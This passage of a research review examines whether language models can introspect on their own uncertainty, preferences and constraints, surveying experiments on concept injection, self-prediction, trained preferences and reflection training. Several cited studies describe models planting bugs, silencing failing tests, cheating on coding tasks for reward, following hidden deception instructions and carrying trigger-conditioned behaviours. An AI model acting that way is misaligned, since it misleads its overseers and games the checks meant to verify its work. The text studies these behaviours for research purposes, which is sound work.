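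The ability to detect injections appears to come from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. Further training, or other changes to the finished model, can raise detection far above its default level with few extra false alarms, so the default rates understate what these models could do. But Singh and colleagues warn that training a model to detect injections may give it a mechanism for that one task and reveal little about a general ability.

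### What this means for reasoning about uncertainty

According to the strong form of the prerequisite claim, a system can't reason about its uncertainty without a metarepresentation such as "my answer was a guess". Gemma 3 27B uses an internal confidence signal to rate its answers, decline questions and catch some of its mistakes. But it detected about 39 percent of injected concepts in Macar and colleagues' main set-up, and 11 percent in Singh and colleagues' replication. If concept injection measured metarepresentation in general, Gemma would seem to reason about its uncertainty with rather little metarepresentation, which would count against the strong claim.

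But failing this test is poor evidence that a model lacks metarepresentations. The test measures only whether a model notices a foreign concept, which it never meets in training. A model could register that it is guessing and still be unable to notice that someone has planted "bread". A model can also carry a signal of the injection internally and still answer "no". In trials where Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied detecting anything, Lederman and Mahowald found that the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as in trials without an injection, but the last layers suppressed the difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a similar drop near the output.

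Models may also handle much of their uncertainty without introspection. Lindsey points out that the circuit a Claude model uses to decide whether it knows a name seems to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about that name. Such a model could answer questions about its knowledge without inspecting the retrieval.

A more relevant experiment would tamper with a model's confidence instead of planting a word. For example, an experimenter could let Gemma give an answer in which it normally has low confidence, push its confidence signal towards certainty, and ask whether its confidence fits the other information it has about the subject. A model that only reads off the signal would report that it is sure, whereas one that represents the signal as its own confidence, and can compare it with other evidence, might report that its confidence is too high. If models that decline questions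 well could never do this, even after training to report such mismatches, there would be stronger evidence against the strong form of the claim than there is now.

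## Comparing a model's self-predictions with an outsider's

Concept injection tests whether a model notices a change in its own state. Other experiments test, without changing that state, whether a model predicts its own behavior better than an outsider does. The outsider is usually a second model that gets the same questions and a record of the first model's past results. If it predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model does, a system could reason about its reliability from public evidence.

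### The third-party standard

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define a model as introspecting only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could by any method that uses no more computation. Without some such limit, an outsider with enough computing power could copy the whole network and read off anything in it, so no model would have privileged access to anything.

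In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. On waking, the person looks at the thermometer and reports a fever. The report is true and the fever caused it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer.

Song and colleagues tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. Four models wrote a sentence and then said whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always said "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, regardless of the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no better than other models that were shown the prompt and the sentence, and neither did better than chance.

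This failure is only weak evidence against privileged access, because the software applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities. The setting can affect the model's activations only through the sampled tokens, so the model had almost no privileged information about it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) avoids this problem because it concerns probabilities that the model computes itself. According to the overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements about matters such as whether a sentence is grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

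### Predicting one's own answers

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B how they would respond in hypothetical situations. A model might have to say what the second character of its response would be if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". It had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

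Models predicted their own behaviour poorly without training, so Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first one's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of prompt that weren't in the training. Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the greater ability of one of them can't explain the difference. More examples didn't help GPT-4o predict Llama either, as its accuracy stopped improving at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples.

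Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 1,000 of another model's answers to change its behaviour, without including any questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 percent. If it had relied on a memorised record of its past behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

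The model may be simulating its own answer. It could work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then read off the "u". Binder and colleagues suggest this themselves, and it would explain why models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the length of a response, since neither is easy to simulate in a single step. This is close to the transparency that Evans and Byrne described, because the model finds out what it would answer by answering. It needs no earlier record of its own tendencies, and the state it relies on is about a mountain rather than the model itself. Lindsey prefers to call this self-modelling or self-simulation, and to keep "introspection" for access to internal states.

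Simulation is also hard to count as privileged access under the third-party standard, because an outsider who can query Llama can give it the original prompt and look at the second character, using no more computation. Song and colleagues still cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, but it passes their test only if the outsider can consult past records but not query the model.

Simulation has a more basic limit for reasoning about reliability. A model that simulates its answer to the award question may find that it would say "Linus Pauling", but this doesn't show whether that answer is right. The advantage in self-prediction also didn't extend to every kind of behaviour. Llama was correct 74.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o 76.5 percent, when predicting whether hints or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would influence Llama's answer.

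In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) looked for the same advantage in models without special training. The models had to predict the first to tenth word of their own response and what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after long reasoning. They also had to identify which of several paraphrased questions had produced a given answer, and write clues from which a fresh copy of the model could guess a secret word. On average, models did better on themselves than other models did on them (p = 0.021).

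Naphade and colleagues forbade written reasoning to stop the models from simulating themselves, but the models could still do so internally, as Binder and colleagues describe. The outsiders also had no record of the target's behaviour, so the result doesn't show that a model can predict itself better from its own states than an outsider could from a good record.

One of their side experiments suggests a simpler source for some self-knowledge. They trained a small model to begin its replies to certain prompts with arbitrary words. Afterwards it could often correctly answer "What will my first word likely be?", although its training included no such questions.

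### Predicting one's own mistakes

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, probably because it knew more of the subject matter. When they could see only the questions, they did about equally well. Llama predicted its own results with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent.

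These two figures are weak evidence on their own. Llama gets about 78 percent of the exam right, so predicting "correct" every time would have scored about the same. A better measure is how often a predictor ranks a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and it scored 0.876 when tested on Phi-3-mini, which was not among the eight. Qwen3-8B scored 0.853 when trained on Phi's own record instead, and Phi's untrained judgement of its own answers scored 0.643.

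So an outside predictor that had never seen Phi's results could predict its errors well. But it could see Phi's answers and check many of them against its own knowledge, which requires knowing the subject but hardly anything about Phi. The predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. On a trivia test, its average calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for a predictor trained on that test, though a simple correction based on 5 percent of the new data reduced the higher figure to 0.031.

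Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Masked by Consensus* that a tie can also hide private information. Language models tend to get the same questions wrong. The three they studied matched in whether they answered correctly on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of maths problems. If Gemma's activations carry information about whether Gemma will succeed, a probe can use it to predict Llama's success too, so the outsider's private information can substitute for the target's.

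Ashuach and colleagues therefore compared probes on the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On all three factual tests, each model's own activations now predicted its correctness better than any other model's did. The advantage was small, about 5 percent of the gap between the best outsider's score and a perfect one. It was near zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from the attempt to retrieve a fact. In maths there was no advantage at any depth, perhaps because a problem that is hard for one model is hard for the others.

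This selection of questions handicaps the outsider, because any information its activations carry about its own success is now misleading. The size of the advantage is therefore hard to interpret. But the handicap exists only if a model's activations carry information about its own success, so there is still a case for some private information. The maths results also show that the selection doesn't automatically produce an advantage. The probes can't show whether the models use this private information.

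### Consistent answers and right answers

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained each of ten open models, together with a probe at the end of the network, to predict how well it would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories left out of training.

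They defined accuracy as the probability p that the model gives the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its answers are:

1 − H/log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks all of them equally often. Suppose that a question has four options and a model gives the same wrong answer nine times in ten, spreading the rest evenly.

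| How the model answers | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer nine times in ten | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Same wrong answer nine times in ten | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Right answer half the time, one wrong answer otherwise | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four options equally often | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that judges itself by its consistency will give itself the same high rating in the first two cases.

Training raised the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73. But in science and medicine, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, even though the training rewarded accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25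 percent, the score for guessing. Confidence in Fleming and Daw's first-order system likewise never falls below chance.

In arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The held-out arithmetic category was easy multiplication, and training had included easy addition and harder multiplication. The held-out medical topics were physiology, skin diseases and ophthalmology, which had less in common with the training topics. When Yax and colleagues gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence again followed consistency. Across all the test questions, confidence tended to follow consistency more as questions got further from the training data.

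The models learned to track consistency early in training, and their accuracy on particular questions only later. Yax and colleagues call tracking consistency "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They call tracking accuracy "third-person", because the model learns its strengths from a record, as an observer would. With a probe in the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency but most of the accuracy tracking disappeared, so the probe wasn't merely copying the output probabilities.

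The label "first-person" goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the experiments didn't compare the models' predictions with an outsider's. A second model might also predict which questions the first will answer inconsistently, for instance by recognizing that they are obscure. The training also left the adjusted networks unable to answer questions, so strictly speaking, each one was predicting how it would have answered before the training. Even so, the results show why an outsider can sometimes predict better than the model itself. If a model is firmly wrong about a subject, its internal state gives no sign of the error, but anyone with its past results can see the pattern.

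### Acting on confidence in a game

Training can shape what a model reports about itself, including predictions of this kind. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) adapted an approach from animal research and had models act on their confidence instead of reporting it. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on some questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, aiming to maximise the team's score. To do well, it should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, and so knew which ones it had got wrong.

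A model might delegate just because a question looks hard, which an outsider could also judge. To account for this, Ackerman controlled for the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

With the controls in place, many of the 17 models were still more likely to answer a question themselves if they had gotten it right before, but the partial correlation was never above 0.3, which accounts for at most 9 percent of the remaining variation. The correlation with the spread of a model's earlier answer probabilities reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, or about 25 percent of the remaining variation. Public signs of difficulty often predicted delegation just as well or better. Several models also misused these signs by delegating more when the answer was a number, although they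 were better than average at such questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team was more accurate than either member alone.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question it has answered before and is told that its earlier answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. It then has to give a different answer. For comparison, Ackerman told the model in other trials that its response had been "lost in transmission". The best models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the increase was only about half of what it would have been for a model that knew its earlier answer.

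A model could also change its answer more often by choosing at random, picking something implausible or becoming more erratic. Only three models, all from OpenAI, showed an increase on both sets of questions that none of these strategies could explain. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, found that when GPT-4o changed its answer on factual questions, it switched to its original second choice 73 percent of the time. Random choice among the other three options would give 33 percent.

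So these models seem to use some information about their own likely answers. They don't need to represent "this is what I said last time" to do this. The instruction could weaken whichever option is currently strongest, so that the second choice wins. The model would then be using a representation of the answer without representing itself as the one who gave it.

### Predicting conduct

The outsider's advantage is clearer for ethical constraints. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured twelve model set-ups on nine tests, including tests of flattery, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each model then predicted how often it would misbehave in each situation. When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour was 0.04. When they saw the exact test questions, it rose to 0.24,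 but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" instead predicted their behaviour as well or slightly better, at 0.28. Given a model's past results, the model's predictions scored 0.19 and an outside analyst's scored 0.28. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make its answers more flattering.

The tests differed greatly in how much of the variation was specific to a particular model. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in which subjects a model finds hard was specific to that model, so a model can predict these limits almost entirely from general knowledge about AI models. Self-knowledge would have been most useful in the tests of company policy, where up to 97 percent was specific to the model, but the models had hardly any.

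The results for explanations are more favourable. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares a model's explanations of its own answer with explanations from another model that gave the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful for predicting what it would do in other cases, even when the other model was stronger. This advantage may come from privileged access, but an explanation is also another sample of the model's behaviour and could help with prediction for that reason. A person who justifies a choice by talking about money shows that they are thinking about money, whether or not it caused the choice.

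Access to activations doesn't automatically help an outsider either. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), strong models predicted whether a particular edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations did not improve these predictions. The tools usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that the feature caused the behaviour. Activations may still contain that information in a form the tools miss.

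### What follows from a tie

If an outsider predicts a model's errors as well as the model does, that degree of accuracy doesn't require privileged access. This counts against any version of the prerequisite claim that says a system needs private knowledge of itself to judge its own reliability. However, the outsider must be working from public evidence. A second language model may instead rely on its own failure to retrieve an award winner's name when it predicts that Llama won't know it. A simple statistical rule that uses only the topic, the wording and past results would be a fairer outsider.

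An outsider's predictions can be as accurate as a model's self-predictions even when the model uses its own states. Similarly, a passenger who knows the distance since the last stop may judge that the tank is nearly empty as accurately as a driver who reads the fuel gauge. Gemma's confidence signal affects its ratings and its decisions to decline, and would still do so if an outsider could predict every one of Gemma's mistakes.

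To find out which source a model relies on, an experimenter has to make the two sources disagree, and could do so by adapting Binder's changed-behaviour test. Suppose researchers teach a model the winners of a few hundred obscure awards, without any text about what it knows, and then ask which award questions it can answer. If the model judges by the type of question, it will still decline them all. If it judges by whether its own retrieval succeeds, it will accept the ones it has learned, and an outsider relying on the model's old record will be wrong about those.

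A model that predicts its success only from the type of question still uses a representation if a state meaning "questions about minor awards usually go wrong" makes it decline to answer. That state carries information about the model's chance of success, but it is about the questions and could be identical in every chatbot. It therefore satisfies the prerequisite claim in the weaker senses and is a possible counterexample to the strongest one, at least if declining on such grounds counts as reasoning about oneself. Such a state is enough as long as the model resembles the systems it learned about. It fails where the model is unusual, such as when it has learned facts that others lack or holds a mistaken belief that others don't share. In those cases the model needs information about itself, from either its own states or its own record.

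## Training in goals and principles, then asking the model about them

Nobody knows for certain what a language model's preferences are, so it is hard to check whether the model describes them accurately. Researchers can get around this by giving the model a preference themselves. They fine-tune it (train it a little further) on examples of behavior that reflects the preference, then ask it to describe itself. If the examples never name the preference, the model can't have copied its answer from them.

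Jan Betley and colleagues used this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned some models on choices such as one between a certain reward and a 50 percent chance of a larger one. In each model's training examples, the chosen option was always the risky one or always the safe one, but neither was labelled as such. Other models learned from code with security holes, or learned a game in which a player has to get someone to say a secret word without saying it first. The models could then describe these habits. Macar and colleagues recount that one trained on insecure code can state, "The code I write is insecure".

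In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the three tasks with open-weight models. They asked each model whether it preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was on a scale from 0 to 100, and which of ten words it wanted the user to say. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models described the trained habit in all answers about risk, 82 percent of those about code, and 72 and 68 percent of those for the secret words "ring" and "spring".

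A model can get such questions right for shallow reasons. The question "Risk or safety?" has only two answers, and training on gambles may just make the model more likely to produce the word "risk".

### Reporting preferences drawn at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, set a harder exam. They invented 100 shoppers, each with one kind of purchase to make, so that Macbeth was always choosing a condo and Thor a refrigerator. Each shopper judged the options by five attributes, with a random weight between −100 and 100 for each, and took the option with the higher total

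Σ wᵢoᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of an attribute and oᵢ is the option's value on it, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor space and −50 for ceiling height, and that two condos are otherwise alike. One with values of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 72 − 40 = 32, and one with values of 0.6 and 0.2 gets 48 − 10 = 38. Macbeth takes the second, which few people would have guessed.

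GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each shopper, without seeing the weights behind them. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices per shopper and worked out from these which weights the models were using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't look back at their choices, the researchers asked how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The answers correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 and 0.50. For the original models, which hadn't seen the shoppers' choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos explains very little of the trained models' accuracy.

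A second round of training, on correct reports for half the shoppers, raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75 in the two models. For new shoppers whose preferences had not been trained into the models, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people is about 0.80. Blandfort and Pawar had less success when they fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned some narrow self-predictions, but these gains didn't transfer broadly, and the training changed the behaviour the models were supposed to predict.

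The weights were Macbeth's, though, and not obviously the model's. A person could study 50 of Macbeth's choices and describe his preferences without sharing them, and the model may likewise have learned a fact about a character. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected, and they acknowledge that training the models to have the preferences may, as a side effect, have taught them to report those preferences.

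### A stored fact or a current goal

In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) warn that fine-tuning a model to take risks may also teach it the statement "I am risk-seeking". The model would then describe itself correctly without drawing on its tendency to take risks, and it would give the same answer even if that tendency disappeared. Betley and colleagues had already conceded that the behavior and the self-description might be "two different effects of the same training data".

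This rival account threatens the prerequisite claim less than it seems to. A stored "I am risk-seeking" represents the model's own tendency, so a model that reasons from it represents the property it is reasoning about. On this account, there is no working connection between the tendency and the description, which Smith required of any useful self-representation. That connection is essential when goals drift, because an agent with only a stored description of its goal would keep giving the same description after the goal had changed.

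One test is to change the model's disposition and ask again. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) did this with models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training on bad examples. The models described themselves as more harmful, and their descriptions shifted back after they were retrained towards good behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code. Both accounts predict this result, because retraining could overwrite a stored fact as easily as the first training wrote it.

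Another observation favours the stored fact, at least at first. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had read documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks and had then learned to cheat on such tasks through rewards. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space, the internal patterns that a model is poised to put into words. They appeared once the model had read the documents, before any training by reward. Training by reward strengthened them, and later safety training weakened them. So a description of some conduct can change a model's internal patterns before the model practises that conduct, although the patterns later change to some extent with what the model practises.

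To separate the two accounts properly, an experimenter would have to remove the disposition without further training, which requires knowing where it is in the model.

### One direction for the habit and the description

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would still produce an accurate self-description. Where a layer normally turns its input x into Wx, they added a single term:

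h = Wx + c(a · x)b.

Fine-tuning sets a and b, which are lists of numbers, while c is a constant. Because a · x is a single number, the new term can only push the model's activations along the direction b, by a larger or smaller amount, for any input. A further experiment used a constant vector trained only to make the responses in the examples more likely. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained habit.

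| What fine-tuning could change | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One direction in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One constant vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had found something similar even when fine-tuning could use 64 directions. Its effects on a question about risk and on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar lay along almost the same line. For a model that had learned to avoid risk, the words closest to this line included "cautious", "lowering" and the Chinese for "reduce".

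The vector therefore probably represents caution in general. It makes the model both choose the safe option and answer "safety" when asked, so the description needs no separate record of the goal. This also counts against the simplest version of the stored-fact explanation, because training added only the vector. Removing it should eliminate both the habit and the description.

This doesn't make the model's description of itself much of an achievement in self-knowledge. Fine-tuning of this kind resembles a permanent concept injection, and Macar and colleagues suggest that the two may share mechanisms. Lindsey's worry about a model that is steered towards love and then reports thinking about love applies here too. A useful control would be to ask the cautious model whether other people are cautious. If it describes everyone as cautious, then nothing in its state marks the caution as its own,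 and it describes itself as cautious only because the question is about "you". The sample questions that Bozoukov and colleagues give are all about the model.

Bozoukov and colleagues also report that the directions for risk and for insecure code are nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. A model given a risk vector described its code as insecure in only about a fifth of answers. Their conclusion that self-awareness is separate for each subject goes further than this evidence supports. The vectors hold what the model learned, and risk and insecure code are different things to learn. Whatever lets the model describe what it learned was there before fine-tuning, and may be the same for both subjects.

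Models find it harder to describe a trained habit that depends on a condition. Wang and colleagues trained models to gamble only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models did so almost perfectly, but they did worse than the original model on questions about whether they had such a trigger. This failure matters more than the successes with plain risk-taking, because most worrying goals are conditional. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also describes a direction inside the model that separates mentioning a trained behaviour from performing it. The two therefore differ inside the model even where they have a common source.

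### When the description lags behind

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model's descriptions of its preferences became more accurate during training. They taught Qwen3-32B the preferences of 100 characters through choices alone, without training it to describe them. Early in training, the model's choices correlated with the intended preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

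So for a time the model acted on preferences it could hardly describe. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the fine-tuning layer by layer, they found that the later copy held the preferences five or six layers earlier. They suspected that the mechanism for describing a state reads from a particular depth, and that a preference stored deeper than that comes too late to be described.

The test of this idea is the best evidence in the study, because the researchers controlled which layers were trained. A smaller, 40-layer model never learned to describe its preferences when they trained all of it. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate. The model had the preferences in both cases, but could describe them well only if the parts that produce its reports had access to them.

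Atkinson and colleagues also trained 32 pairs of models on one character each. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated how much every fine-tuned component contributed to choosing and to describing, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, choosing and describing both depended most on layer 38. In the others, describing also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

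The two groups overlap, and some accurate models had low similarity. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models might be "correct confabulators", which describe themselves accurately through a process that doesn't use the preference. If so, the rival account could be true of some models but not others that had the same training, and we couldn't tell which from correct answers alone.

### Rules a model follows but can't list

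Unlike preferences, which draw a model towards something, ethical constraints mostly forbid things. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (Agarwal, 2026) used a ban on garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar as a harmless stand-in for an ethical constraint. Agarwal fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without these ingredients, either by training it to imitate recipes that lacked them or by rewarding it for leaving them out, but never told the model about the ban. On new dishes, the share of ingredient lists that left out all five rose from 4 percent to about 90 percent.

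The model got worse at saying what it avoided. When Agarwal asked which traditional ingredients it would leave out, it named an average of 0.48 of the five before training, 0.16 after imitation and 0.07 after training by reward. This drop shows less than it seems to, because the untrained model had no ban to report and the trained model had learned not to produce the words that a correct answer requires.

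Agarwal also asked what a professional chef would use in a traditional version of the dish. The untrained model included at least one of the five ingredients 93 percent of the time, while the trained models did so 36 and 14 percent of the time. The trained models had learned to avoid certain words whoever was cooking, which doesn't amount to a rule about themselves. Agarwal then tried to teach the distinction by rewarding the model for leaving the ingredients out when it spoke for itself and including them when it described a chef, but the model ended up including them almost everywhere.

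Yet the trained model's answer to "what ingredients would you personally use?" correctly predicted whether an ingredient would be missing from its recipe 87.8 percent of the time. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient was right 77.4 percent of the time, and the best probe of its activations was right 83.8 percent. The model can predict what it will leave out by planning the dish, without needing to represent the ban as a ban. This is close to Byrne's account of intention, in which people learn what they intend by considering what they are going to do.

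### Training the reflection instead of the conduct

These experiments all trained a model to behave in a certain way and then checked whether it could describe that behavior. Gurnee and colleagues reversed the order, using a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 work on 10,000 tasks, interrupted each one at a random turn, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

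To get a good answer, they showed Haiku twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection of a few paragraphs applying them to the case. In one example, Haiku had silenced a failing test by making a form's save function do nothing, and in its reflection it called this deceptive. They then removed the principles and fine-tuned Haiku to write the reflection given only the task and the question. They trained it only on the reflection, so no example taught it to do the task differently.

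In the tests that followed, nobody asked Haiku to reflect, and it wrote no reflections. One test used 27 long transcripts in which an agent had searched for software bugs, found none and planted one. Haiku had to take over from the agent and summarise the progress so far. The other test used 100 short role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive. In one, a legal assistant was instructed to exaggerate a client's risks so that the firm could charge more. Another model graded the replies from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (openly dishonest).

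Reflection training made words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" more active in the J-space before Haiku began its reply. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for such words from both the original and the trained model, 176 directions in the first test and 63 in the second.

| Average dishonesty | Original | Trained | Original, words removed | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
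| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The result for planted bugs is the closest thing yet to a test of whether ethical reasoning requires particular representations. The experimenters trained a set of representations into the model, and its conduct improved. Training improved the score by 0.18 points with the representations in place, but by only 0.03 once they were removed. The same removal did not change the original model's score.

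For hidden instructions, removing the words eliminated only about a quarter of the trained model's advantage. The trained model's dishonesty score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, a rise about half the size of the original gain, but the original model became more dishonest too. The fair comparison is therefore between the two models without the words, where the trained model is still ahead by 0.25, compared with 0.33 before. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the remaining advantage may depend on words outside their list or on changes that their lens misses.

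Even the stronger result applies only to the honesty that training added. The original Haiku was already fairly honest about planted bugs, and it stayed so without the 176 words. Its honesty must have come from something else, so these representations aren't necessary for honest conduct in general.

Removing words like "honestly" and "truth" may also simply have made it harder for the model to write an admission, without affecting the reasoning behind it. The gain on planted bugs came mainly from outright admissions, and a model may need those words to write one. Comparison with the original model can't rule this out, because that model seldom made such plain admissions. A better check would have the trained model choose between two ready-made summaries, one honest and one not, so that it wouldn't have to produce the words itself.

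The words don't show what is being represented, either. "Honest" might describe the model's own commitment, or just one of the available summaries. In the second case, the model is reasoning about the situation, as the transparency account holds, without metarepresentation. Still, this experiment and the ones on risk together show that training a model to describe a disposition can produce the behavior, and vice versa. That makes a good case that describing a disposition and acting on it can share internal states.

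### Judging harm and declining

A model that refuses a harmful request may not be refusing because it has judged the request harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harm signal made models judge harmless requests harmful, while strengthening the refusal signal tended to make them refuse without changing their judgement of the request. Even without such intervention, a model may refuse a request that it internally judges harmless. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a related separation between producing harmful text and recognising or explaining the harm.

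The two abilities also formed at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, followed the open model OLMo-3 through its training. The model's representation of right and wrong had largely formed early in the first phase, in which a model only learns to predict text. Later training rotated that representation once, by about 40 degrees, without rebuilding it. The refusal mechanism appeared only in the later training and drew little on what had formed before.

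Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the model's moral representation between matched requests to see which decisions changed. The model's moral judgements depended on much of that representation, but its refusals responded to little more than a single signal of harm. About three quarters of what drove the refusals was outside the moral representation.

This causal result comes from one model and 42 pairs of requests, and other model families differ. Llama's refusals seem to draw on moral content broadly, and the evidence on Qwen is unclear. GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, reasons in writing before it answers, and that reasoning can lead it either to refuse or to comply. *HARC* (2026) describes a training method that links the harm and refusal signals. The gap between these signals therefore results from how developers trained particular models, and refusal does not require it.

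The gap may also be narrower in practice than the internal signals suggest. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared readings of the harm signal with what models did. At an equal rate of false alarms, the readings identified harmful requests no better than the models' refusals did. In a sample of twelve replies where a model had seemed to recognise harm and answer anyway, two were refusals in unusual words, about half were hedged or cleaned-up answers, and only three or four complied outright.

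A refusal is therefore poor evidence that a model has reasoned about an ethical constraint. To refuse, the model has to use some representation of harm, but in OLMo-3 that representation is a small part of what the model could have used. Haiku's honesty about planted bugs after reflection training depended on a wider set of ethical concepts. Practice may explain the difference. Developers drill models in refusing, but not in owning up to planted bugs, and a drilled response can depend on a simple cue, much as Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage without using the part of its J-space that named the language.

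Neither line of work identifies a representation of the constraint as the model's own. Agarwal's question about the chef suggests a way to look for one. If a hospital assistant must not disclose a patient's records, researchers could ask it what the patient's doctor may see. If it refuses to disclose the records but answers correctly about the doctor, it is at least keeping track of whom the rule binds. If it refuses both requests, it has probably learned to avoid the subject, as Llama learned to avoid garlic.

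## Goal drift and misjudged ability in models at work

Most AI agents get their goals from a few sentences in a prompt, and the people who use them rarely see their activations. Researchers who study agents on realistic tasks therefore work from the written goal, the log of the agent's actions, and the agent's statements about itself. They can measure how far an agent strayed from its goal or how badly it misjudged its ability, but they usually have to guess what it represented internally at the time.

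### A fund manager under pressure

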